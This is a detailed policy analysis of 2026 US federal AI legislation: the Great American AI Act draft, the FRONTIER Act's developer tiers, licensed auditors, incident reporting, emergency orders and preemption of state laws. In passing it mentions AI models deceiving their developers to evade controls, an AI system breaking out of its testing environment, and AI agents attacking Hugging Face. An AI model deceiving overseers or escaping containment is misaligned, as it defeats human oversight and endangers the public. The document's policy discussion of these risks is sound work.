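Title II is mostly about collecting information. Employers must already give 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs. If AI was a substantial factor, the notice would also have to describe the AI, estimate its share of the job losses and list any retraining the employer had offered. The Labor Department would forecast employment two, four and eight years ahead in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI. It would also study an assistance program for workers who lose their jobs to AI, but the draft would not create one.

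The draft leaves out most of what Blackburn's would regulate. It has no rules on children's safety or copyright, does not change Section 230, and gives the public no new right to sue developers. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), Trahan said the draft was "not the one AI framework to rule them all" and that it focused on catastrophic risks and near-term effects on workers.

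### Duties for frontier developers

For Title I, Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, borrowed heavily from the state frontier laws. They kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and divided developers by their revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates:

| Duty | Frontier developer (more than $50 million) | Large frontier developer (more than $500 million) |
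|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Hire a licensed auditor every six months | No | Yes |

The $50 million revenue minimum is new. A developer with less revenue still has basic duties under the state laws but would have none under Title I's transparency and audit rules. The exemption would mostly help companies with plenty of investors' money and few sales, whose models could be as dangerous as anyone else's. Trahan defended the revenue limits by saying that a two-person start-up without a legal team should not face these rules, but such a start-up could hardly afford to train a frontier model.

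The draft's incident rules would go further than the states' by requiring developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control of the model, even if nobody had been hurt. Developers would also have to report any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which could include every time a user tricks a chatbot into answering a question it should refuse. CAISI might then get thousands of trivial reports unless the Commerce Department narrowed the definition. However, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that, unlike the state laws, the draft doesn't cover models that deceive their developers to evade controls.

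A company would have 15 days to report an incident to CAISI, the same deadline as in California. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The draft would also require CAISI to set up a confidential channel for large developers to report catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. It doesn't clearly require developers to use the channel, whereas the state laws require regular summaries.

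Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in would enforce the rules. If the federal government sued over the same violations, a state would have to pause its lawsuit until the federal case ended. A federal government that wanted to protect a company could therefore stall a state's lawsuit by filing its own and pursuing it slowly.

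Employers could not retaliate against workers who reported violations of federal AI law. A worker who won a retaliation case would get their job back and double the lost pay. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, objected that the ban would not protect someone who reported a serious danger when no law had been broken. The objection matters because most ways of training a dangerous model are legal.

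Bullock thought the draft's main advantage over the state laws was the power to write detailed rules, which would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for the published documents. His example was xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. The department could, but he doubted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would make this a priority.

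CAISI would get a basis in law and an authorized budget of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, compares this with $15 million now, so the budget would grow almost sevenfold, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large developers, and pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale.

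### Licensed auditors

The biggest new idea in Title I is independent verification organizations (IVOs). CAISI would license these private bodies and check that they were independent of the AI industry. Each large developer would hire an IVO to verify that the developer followed the law and to judge whether it was managing catastrophic risk well enough. The second task goes beyond the Illinois audit, which covers only compliance.

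Under the draft, a company manages a model's risk well enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, which is an expected loss of $100 million. If the auditor expects the model to bring $1 billion in benefits, the model passes, even though the possible damage is 100 times the draft's threshold for a catastrophe.

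Weighing risks against benefits is sensible, but nobody can estimate the probability of such an event with much confidence. The draft also doesn't specify whose benefits count. Most of the gains might go to the company and its customers, even though everyone would bear the risk.

An auditor would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. If it learned something that undermined an earlier favorable finding, it would have seven days to tell CAISI, and the developer would have another seven days to respond. But Bullock found it unclear what would happen if a company's safeguards were inadequate. The draft has penalties for failing to hire an auditor, blocking access, keeping poor records or filing a misleading report, but no clear penalty for ignoring the auditor's advice. The company has to describe what action, "if any", it has taken in response.

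The public would also learn less about each company from the federal audits than from the redacted Illinois audits. The federal audits would go to CAISI, which would publish only combined findings, and they would be exempt from public records requests.

Auditors would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they audited, unless their willful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. Immunity would also remove a strong reason for auditors to be careful, which matters because they depend on developers for business. The main safeguard left would be CAISI's power to revoke an auditor's license.

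Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins, supported the system in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. She argued that it would draw money and talent into measuring AI risk, which now gets a "rounding error" compared with the tens of billions spent on building AI. Her argument is persuasive, although the field would have to grow very quickly. The draft gives the Commerce Department 60 days to establish CAISI and three more months to appoint its director. The director would then have about seven months to write the rules and license the first auditors before large developers had to hire them.

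### What section 121 would take from the states

In return for these duties, section 121 would bar states for three years from passing, keeping or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before deployment, such as training or fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it is safe to release. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and would keep their general laws and common-law remedies, such as suits over defective products.

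Section 121 would override state laws on the development of any AI model, but the federal duties on safety and audits cover only frontier models from companies with more than $50 million in revenue. A state law on the development of smaller models would therefore lose its force without any federal rule to replace it.

Section 121 would apply as soon as the act became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and California could not enforce its own framework requirement during that year. The ban, the transparency and audit duties, and CAISI's legal basis would all expire after three years. A large developer might go through only four or five audits before Congress had to renew the system.

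Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and "preempt" California's AB 2013 and part of its SB 942. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* pointed out that the draft itself doesn't distinguish between the two. In practice, a federal duty would replace each "federalized" state law. AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, would have no federal replacement. SB 942 requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate, and voluntary standards would replace the preempted part.

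Bullock expected courts to strike down several other state laws as well:

| State law | Lori Trahan's office | Bullock |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | "Federalized" | Preempted |
| California's AB 2013 on training data | Preempted | Almost certainly preempted |
| Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material | Not listed | Almost certainly preempted |
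| Colorado's replacement for SB24-205 | Not listed | Almost certainly preempted |
| Idaho's law on chatbots and children | Not listed | Uncertain |
| General laws against discrimination | Kept | Kept |

He reasons that courts look at what a law does as well as what it is called. Congress had barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California tried to ban the sale of meat from pigs treated inhumanely. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate. A state law that technically regulates the use of AI could fail in the same way if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

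Suppose a state forbids chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. If a company can comply by adding a filter, the law probably regulates deployment and survives. If filters don't work well enough and the company has to retrain the model, it could argue that the state is regulating development. Trahan admitted to Hendrix that the line was "genuinely difficult" to draw, but she wanted states to be able to pass such laws and asked critics to show her where the wording failed.

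### Who objected, and how the sponsors answered

The draft's opponents mostly objected to section 121. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call. On June 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter in which state legislators objected to freezing their laws at a time of rapid change. The signers included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

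Trahan answered that she would preempt state laws only for the "strongest possible federal standard", and that preemption without one would be a moratorium. Her draft is stronger than the state laws on audits and rulemaking. But it is not the strongest standard possible, because it copies California's 15-day deadline when two states had chosen 72 hours, and it protects fewer whistleblowers than it could.

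She also pointed to the three-year limit, which would make Congress return to the subject. That is better than permanent preemption, but three years is a long time in AI. All three states passed their frontier laws in less than a year, and the ban would stop them from strengthening those laws as models became more dangerous. Bullock thought losing the ability to strengthen the laws mattered more than losing the existing ones.

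In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an opinion article in Bloomberg Government, Obernolte and Trahan argued that protection should not depend on a person's "zip code". This is a good reason for a federal law, but federal minimum standards that states could exceed would meet it as well as a law that barred stricter state rules. Their stronger argument is that developers need a single set of rules. More than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, disputed this in a letter of June 18, published in Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). They said that states had deliberately harmonized their laws and that the feared patchwork "has not materialized".

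The same letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), accepted that parts of the draft were worthwhile, including transparency for the largest developers, but said Congress could pass them "on their own merits". That was possible in principle, but with Republicans in control of the House and Obernolte insisting on preemption, Trahan had little reason to think she could get those parts without it.

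House Democratic leaders were working on their own plan. The *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), which Ted Lieu and two other Democrats issued on the day of the draft's release, said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu, who had led the 2024 task force with Obernolte, later complained that there were "a lot of issues it does not cover", according to Legis1. Bullock, who considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, replied to the joint statement by asking which bill did meet the moment. Comprehensive bills invite complaints like Lieu's, because when a draft covers topics as varied as layoffs and liquid cooling for data centers, people reasonably ask why it has nothing on children or privacy.

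The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave the draft a "hard no" despite its workforce provisions and called it a giveaway to the AI industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Trahan replied that Congress couldn't write good policy on jobs without accurate data. That is true, but the draft would limit state law immediately and offer the unions surveys, notices and a study in return.

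Industry was friendlier to the draft. The trade groups BSA and ITI supported it, according to Hendrix. NetChoice, also a trade group, backed the effort in general but told Roll Call that the "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. J.B. Branch, AI counsel at the consumer group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that the rules were "just words on paper" without enough federal staff to enforce them.

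The draft also lacked clear Republican support. Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

Bullock thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, but that its sponsors could fix it. He expected that if section 121 displaced only the state rules that Title I replaced, most AI safety groups would support the draft or become neutral, and child safety advocates might drop their opposition. He also warned that without a law, the government would keep making decisions about AI models case by case, on doubtful legal authority. On June 12, for example, the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from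 the public.

### One part becomes a bill

On July 23, seven weeks after releasing the draft, the same six House members introduced a revised version of its rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Scott Peters, one of the Democrats, credited researchers, experts and advocates with making the bill more "targeted", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) from Jay Obernolte's office. Suhas Subramanyam, another Democrat, said Congress needed something that could "actually pass" before the end of the session. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described the act as legislative text for one part of the earlier draft.

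The sponsors dropped the broader workforce, cybersecurity and research titles from their main bill. Some of the provisions could still pass separately. The CREATE AI Act, for example, would also put the National AI Research Resource into law, and Congress could renew the cybersecurity law on its own, although Roll Call reported that political disputes had held up a long-term renewal. The dropped workforce provisions included job forecasts, a study of help for displaced workers, and a requirement for employers to disclose AI-related layoffs. Connecticut has passed its own layoff disclosure requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

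## The FRONTIER Act: basic duties for the largest developers

H.R. 9925, the bill that Obernolte and Trahan took from the Great American AI Act, is 74 pages long, a little over a quarter as long as the draft. It is a narrow accountability bill that deals only with catastrophic risk from frontier models and state laws on that subject. Most developers would have duties much like those in the state laws, but the largest would also need a licensed outside body to judge their safety measures at least twice a year. The secretary of commerce could order any frontier developer to stop using a dangerous model.

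### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model. It sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, counted on the first day of each month. Spending includes development, training, security and evaluation, but apparently not the cost of running a finished model for customers. A company must pass both the revenue and spending tests to enter a higher tier.

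| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | Any | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published framework and yearly compliance audit | No | Yes | Yes |
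| Registration, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO | No | No | Yes |

Three hypothetical companies that have each trained a frontier model show how the tiers work. A chatbot company with $40 billion in revenue and $60 billion in AI spending over the period is a very large developer. A coding-tool company with $900 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending is a large developer. A research lab that has spent $12 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing falls into the lowest tier, although it has spent four times as much as the coding-tool company.

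Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who strongly supports the bill, pointed out this gap and suggested that meeting either test should make a developer "very large". The same change would make sense one tier down. The lab would need no safety framework or auditor, and it would have to publish a report on its model only if it gave outsiders access. The revenue test does little except create this gap, because the kind of two-person start-up Trahan wanted to protect would never spend $1 billion.

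The bill also counts the revenue and spending of a company's affiliates, which should stop a rich company from avoiding the rules by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. But it defines affiliates only by control "through an intermediary", so a parent that owns its AI lab directly might not count. This is probably a drafting mistake. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, found others, including several broken cross-references.

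A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run most of the system and could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The bill requires the official to consider advances in algorithms when setting the thresholds, which is odd, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the computation threshold. If a company learned to train a model as dangerous as those the bill covers with 5 × 10^25 operations, none of the bill's duties would apply to that model until Congress changed the law.

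King would let the official move the computation threshold in either direction. He would also prefer to cover any model that scores high enough on tests of dangerous abilities, however little computation went into it. Test scores are a better guide to danger than computation, but with a test-based rule, a developer couldn't be sure before training whether the law would apply.

### Catastrophic risks and safety incidents

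The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the states do, with the same limits for a single incident (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage) and the same three routes to harm. The main difference is that the bill adds cyber weapons to the weapons a model might help someone develop or release. This is useful because, under the state laws, a criminal gang that used a model to write destructive malware might not count, since humans were directing the model. The definition still leaves out slow or scattered harm. If a model helped thousands of unconnected fraudsters steal $2 billion, no single incident would come near the limit.

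Developers would have to report four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in the way the state laws describe. As in the June draft, theft and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt.

The sponsors clearly responded to criticism of their June draft. They removed the vague item on failed "risk-mitigation measures" from the list of reportable incidents, since it could have sent the government too many reports of tricked chatbots, and they added deception to the list. They also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. They kept the 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers.

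Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, referred to that week's news of an AI system breaking out of its developer's testing environment. She said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to Jay Obernolte's office. The bill would probably require the developer to report a case like this as a loss of control. But it doesn't define "loss of control", and a company could argue that a model trying to pass a hacking test was doing what its developer had asked.

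The incident report would also be confidential. From 2028, the under secretary would give Congress and the president a yearly summary with no company names. The public might never find out which company was involved in such an incident, even though the government would know about it within days.

### Reports, frameworks and audits

All frontier developers would have to publish a report when they released a new frontier model or substantially modified an existing one. The report would cover matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, and any assessments of catastrophic risk the developer made under its framework. A company in the lowest tier wouldn't need a framework, so its report might contain nothing about catastrophic risk.

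Large developers would have to publish a framework and follow it. They would choose their own danger thresholds, as under the state laws, but the under secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Bullock valued this kind of rulemaking in the June draft, but it would help only if the under secretary wrote demanding rules.

A large developer would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. The auditor would need experience with frontier safety but not a license. The rules on the auditor's independence and on publishing the results match those in Illinois.

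A large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration, which for a private company would include a list of everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. As under the state laws, a large developer would also have to send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The June draft did not clearly require these summaries.

### Licensed assessors for the largest companies

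A compliance audit can't show that a framework is any good. King compares it to a professor glancing at an essay to check that it addresses the question, when the hard part is judging whether the argument is sound. IVOs, the licensed private bodies from the June draft, would make that harder judgment for very large developers, assessing whether a company's framework, management and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including the risk from models it uses only internally.

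To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff. The under secretary would have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The IVO could keep the license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out, so IVOs would have a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

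An IVO would report at least every six months and could choose to report more often. Suppose it finds that the chatbot company's safeguards against biological misuse are weak:

1. The company and the under secretary receive the report at the same time, so the company can't get the findings softened before the government sees them.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do.
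3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the government its response with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

Under the June draft, the public would have seen only combined findings for the whole industry. The weak point is that the bill has no clear penalty for a company that honestly replies that it will change nothing, although a company would break the law by sending no response or a misleading one. The under secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but those rules are part of the licensing system for IVOs, and it is uncertain whether they could bind a developer.

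If an IVO decides that a model's safeguards are inadequate and that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then consider an emergency order.

The most serious objection to this system is that developers would choose their own assessors. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argued that this creates a conflict of interest and proposed making developers buy liability insurance instead, since insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risk. Fathom, a group that promotes the IVO model, sees competition between verifiers as a strength of the bill.

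King thinks competition would reward good work because no developer wants a slow or incompetent assessor. That is probably true, but a developer might want a fast, competent and lenient one. His better argument is that an IVO could lose its license for biased or careless work. That threat would deter such work only if the under secretary could detect it before a disaster. The bill also keeps the June draft's immunity from most lawsuits, which removes another deterrent. Even if willful misconduct killed someone, a plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence.

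The bill is also uneven on conflicts of interest. It bars compliance auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or accepting a fee that depends on the result, but it leaves the rules for IVOs, whose judgment matters more, to the under secretary.

### How much risk is acceptable

IVOs would apply the June draft's test, under which mitigation is at an "acceptable level" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Some such comparison is necessary because a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would forbid almost every frontier model. But the test works badly for a model with very large benefits, since they could outweigh even a large catastrophic risk.

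Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits but worries about an attack that would kill 1,000 people. If it values each life at $13 million, roughly the figure US transportation regulators use, the attack would cost $13 billion. The model would pass the test even if the IVO were certain the attack would happen. No sensible assessor would approve it, and the secretary could issue an emergency order, but the definition alone would not justify a refusal.

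The definition has a more practical problem when the risk is smaller. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $130 million. A safeguard that cost $10 million and halved the chance would reduce the expected loss by $65 million, so the company ought to add it. But the model already passes without it, because the definition compares the model's total benefits with its total risk. A better test would also compare the benefit of each further safeguard with its cost.

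The answer also depends on what the IVO compares the model with. If customers could use a rival's slightly older model instead, releasing this one might add only a small part of the $20 billion in benefits. The bill doesn't say which comparison to make. The under secretary could and should specify one in the minimum requirements for assessments, because otherwise a developer could look for the IVO with the most generous method.

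### Emergency orders

Developers would not need permission to release a model. But if a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict its release, internal use or even development. S. 5616 and S. 2938 would have controlled a model's release much more than its use inside the company.

The secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. Suppose the secretary serves an order on June 1:

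- The company has until June 11 to ask for a hearing.
- If it asks on the last day, the secretary must hold the hearing and decide by July 11. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- The provisional order ends by July 16, 45 days after it began. By then, the secretary must have issued a final order with a written finding, or the company is free to continue.
- A final order issued on July 14 lasts until October 12, 90 days later. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding each time.

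Only the federal courts in Washington, DC could review the order, and until it was final they could hear only constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose its main product for more than six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. If the secretary let the provisional order expire, a court might never decide whether it had been justified. However, the secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts and would have to send Congress a copy of every order within three days.

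This compromise would be reasonable if "imminent" had a clear meaning, but the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Because the definition requires the risk to be present or impending, rather than the attack itself, a model that might help with an attack several years from now arguably meets it today. A court would probably read "imminent" more strictly, but the secretary would act before any court ruled.

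An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly work with them. It would not bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights, so the power is much less effective for an open model.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This partly responds to the June export controls on Fable 5, which the Institute for Law & AI had criticized for giving the affected company no due process. The bill would let a company sue to stop such a restriction. But the rule depends on the government's reason for acting, so an administration that cited another national security concern could argue that section 8 didn't apply.

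### What the penalties would mean

Most violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company at the spending threshold for a very large developer, $10 billion over 36 months, spends about $9 million a day on AI. The largest fine for one continuing violation would therefore be about 11 percent of that spending.

The penalty weighs less on richer companies. The invented chatbot company spends about $55 million a day on AI, so a $1 million fine would be less than 2 percent of that, and a month of daily fines would total less than one day's revenue. The coding company spends about $2.7 million a day and takes in about $820,000, so the same fine would exceed its revenue for the day. Congress could correct this by setting the maximum fine as a share of revenue.

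The US attorney general, or any state attorney general who had opted into the system, could also ask a court to order compliance, and even the richest company would find it hard to ignore a court. Fines would multiply if a company committed several violations at once. A company that only failed to register would pay much less, $10,000 a day.

Violating an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day. That is slightly more than a company that barely qualifies as very large spends on AI each day, but less than a fifth of what the chatbot company spends. A person who willfully violated an order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which may deter executives more than the fine.

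### A compliance calendar

Suppose the bill became law on January 1, 2027, though this is very unlikely. The New York and Illinois laws take effect that day, and the current Congress ends two days later. Suppose also that the under secretary licensed the first IVO nine months after the bill became law.

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Section 9 blocks the state rules it covers. Developers must publish reports on new models. The secretary can issue emergency orders. |
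| June 30, 2027 | The under secretary must have issued rules on frameworks, IVO licenses and model modifications, and opened a channel for incident reports. |
| January 1, 2028 | Large developers must have published frameworks, registered and hired compliance auditors. |
| October 1, 2028 | Very large developers must have hired an IVO. |
| April 1, 2029 | The first IVO reports are due, if the developers waited until the deadline to hire. |

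The federal duty to report incidents within 72 hours depends on a reporting channel that might not exist for six months. Meanwhile, California could no longer enforce its reporting rule, and New York's and Illinois's would never take effect. A company whose model weights were stolen in February might have no legal duty to tell any AI regulator. The gap for frameworks could last a year.

The requirement to hire an IVO has the least certain start date. It would apply to very large developers one year after the under secretary licenses the first IVO. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, but the bill sets no deadline for granting the first license, so the requirement might never take effect.

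Delay is quite likely because the bill creates the under secretary's office in one line of its definitions section. The LessWrong post said the June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year and special powers to hire technical experts. H.R. 9925 doesn't mention CAISI, authorizes no money for the new office and lets it charge only registration fees. The secretary would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation, unlike every other under secretary of commerce. The new office would then have less than six months to hire staff and write rules for an industry of assessors that barely exists.

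### What section 9 would leave to the states

Section 9 forbids states to adopt or enforce rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to that risk, or incident reporting. It is narrower than section 121 of the June draft, which would have blocked state laws on the development of any AI model. Under section 9, states keep their general laws, their rules on how businesses and people use AI, their laws protecting children, and control over their own purchases.

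| State rule | Effect of section 9 |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers must publish safety frameworks | Blocked |
| Frontier developers must have a yearly audit | Blocked |
| Companies may not punish employees who report dangers | Probably kept |
| Developers must publish summaries of their training data | Probably kept |
| Chatbots must have safeguards for children | Kept |
| Developers of medical AI must report errors that injure patients | Possibly blocked |
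| Nobody may release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Unclear |

The medical example is uncertain because the part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". Its heading refers to frontier AI, but its text covers any model and isn't limited to catastrophes. Brad Carson similarly warned in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that courts might apply the clause to laws that protect patients and consumers. The sponsors could easily fix this by limiting the clause to frontier models and catastrophic risk.

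Section 9 might not block a state ban on releasing dangerous models (last row), because such a ban doesn't require disclosure, audits or incident reports. Oddly, states would then lose their mild transparency laws but could perhaps pass a much harsher law. A developer would certainly argue that the ban conflicted with the federal system as a whole, and it might win.

Even the word "new" is unclear. King writes that the bill preempts "new state rules", which could mean that existing ones survive. But Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes that states have already enacted, such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The word "enforce" supports the office's reading, since a state can only enforce a law it already has. California could still argue in court that its 2025 duties were not new, and a clearer definition would avoid years of litigation.

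Section 9 covers much less than the June draft's three-year ban, but it would last until Congress repealed it. On frontier safety, that is a poor trade for the states, because the broader laws the new bill leaves in place were never the main target.

### Reactions to the bill

Safety groups liked H.R. 9925 much more than the June draft. Bullock, who had thought the draft did more harm than good, called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. He also mentioned remaining flaws and thought the bill would be hard to pass. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called it "meaningfully better" but said important issues remained. Trahan's office chose these comments, so they are naturally favorable, but their reservations are useful.

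The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. This would probably do the most good for the least trouble of all the proposed changes, since developers already comply with California's law and could continue to for another year or two.

Carson also objected to the immediate preemption and the lack of an expiration date. He thought the bill left the decision to release a dangerous model to companies with a strong incentive to release it. That is accurate even for very large developers, because an IVO judges their safety measures but doesn't approve each release. He gave the sponsors credit for letting the government halt a model after its release.

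Americans for Responsible Innovation, Carson's group, added that employees would have no way to report a violation of the act. The bill does let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially, and employees could presumably use that channel. But violating a framework isn't a critical safety incident, and the bill wouldn't stop a company from firing an employee for making a report. In this respect the bill is weaker than the June draft, which would have protected some whistleblowers, although the protections in California and Illinois would probably survive.

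StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reported that state legislators opposed the June draft, citing the concerns of parents, artists and consumers, among others. Civil rights groups also objected. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) that people could lose jobs, housing and health care because of faulty AI. H.R. 9925 contains no federal protection against these harms, but it leaves states much freer to deal with them. It does not help state legislators who want to strengthen their frontier laws.

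Industry was cautious. TechNet, which represents technology executives, welcomed the "continued evolution of the conversation" and said it wanted a federal framework, but did not endorse the bill or object to any part of it. This may reflect mixed feelings, since the largest companies would gain a single national standard but would have to open their records to an IVO.

After seven weeks of talks with critics and supporters, the sponsors changed the text to answer most of the earlier criticism. In statements at the bill's introduction, Trahan defended preemption as "a single, clear national standard" and Peters contrasted it with a "fifty-state patchwork", but neither explained why the three-year limit had been removed. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said tying the rules to AI spending would spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape. Subramanyam conceded the bill was "not perfect"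 and called it only a first step.

### In committee

The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on September 17 that eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer without reaching the House floor.

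A day earlier, Trahan, Obernolte and eight other members had written to House leaders after the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, calling such incidents "warning shots". In the letter, they asked the leaders to advance bills that committees had already approved and bills ready for committee consideration (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Ted Lieu, who had found the June draft inadequate, also signed. H.R. 9925 will expire on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

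## The Senate leaders' draft of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz tried to write a law on the catastrophic risks of AI. Thune, by then majority leader, had worked with Klobuchar before, on S. 3312. Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, which would handle the bill. He was an unlikely partner because a year earlier he had proposed exempting AI companies from existing federal rules.

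### Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Cruz published a light-touch framework for AI law on September 10, 2025, and introduced a bill, the SANDBOX Act, at the same time. *September 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) described the framework as built around the bill. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under relaxed rules while the government watches the results.

Suppose a company sells software that reads X-rays and wants to update it every week, but a Food and Drug Administration rule requires a new submission for each significant change. Under the bill, it could seek a waiver:

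1. The company applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It names the rule, describes the benefits of waiving it and explains how it would protect patients.
2. The office sends the application to the FDA, which normally has 90 days to decide. If the FDA doesn't answer, the office can assume that it has no objection.
3. With a waiver, the company can update its software freely for two years. It can renew the waiver several times, for up to ten years in total.

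This could help companies whose products fall under old rules, though an overworked agency might let a risky application through by missing the deadline. The bill would do little about frontier models, because Congress had not passed any rules on them for an agency to waive.

Cruz also promised to revive the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Biometric Update. It reported that trade groups for large technology companies supported the SANDBOX Act, but that no senator had cosponsored the bill. The White House held similar views. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in an interview summarized by the consulting firm FGS Global (2025) that Europe's comprehensive AI Act was "not at all the way the U.S. is approaching this".

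### A near-agreement in July

By the summer of 2026, Cruz was negotiating over new federal duties. According to FGS Global (2026), he planned a committee markup for July but did not say which proposals it would cover. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Cruz then canceled a markup before the August recess to focus on child safety.

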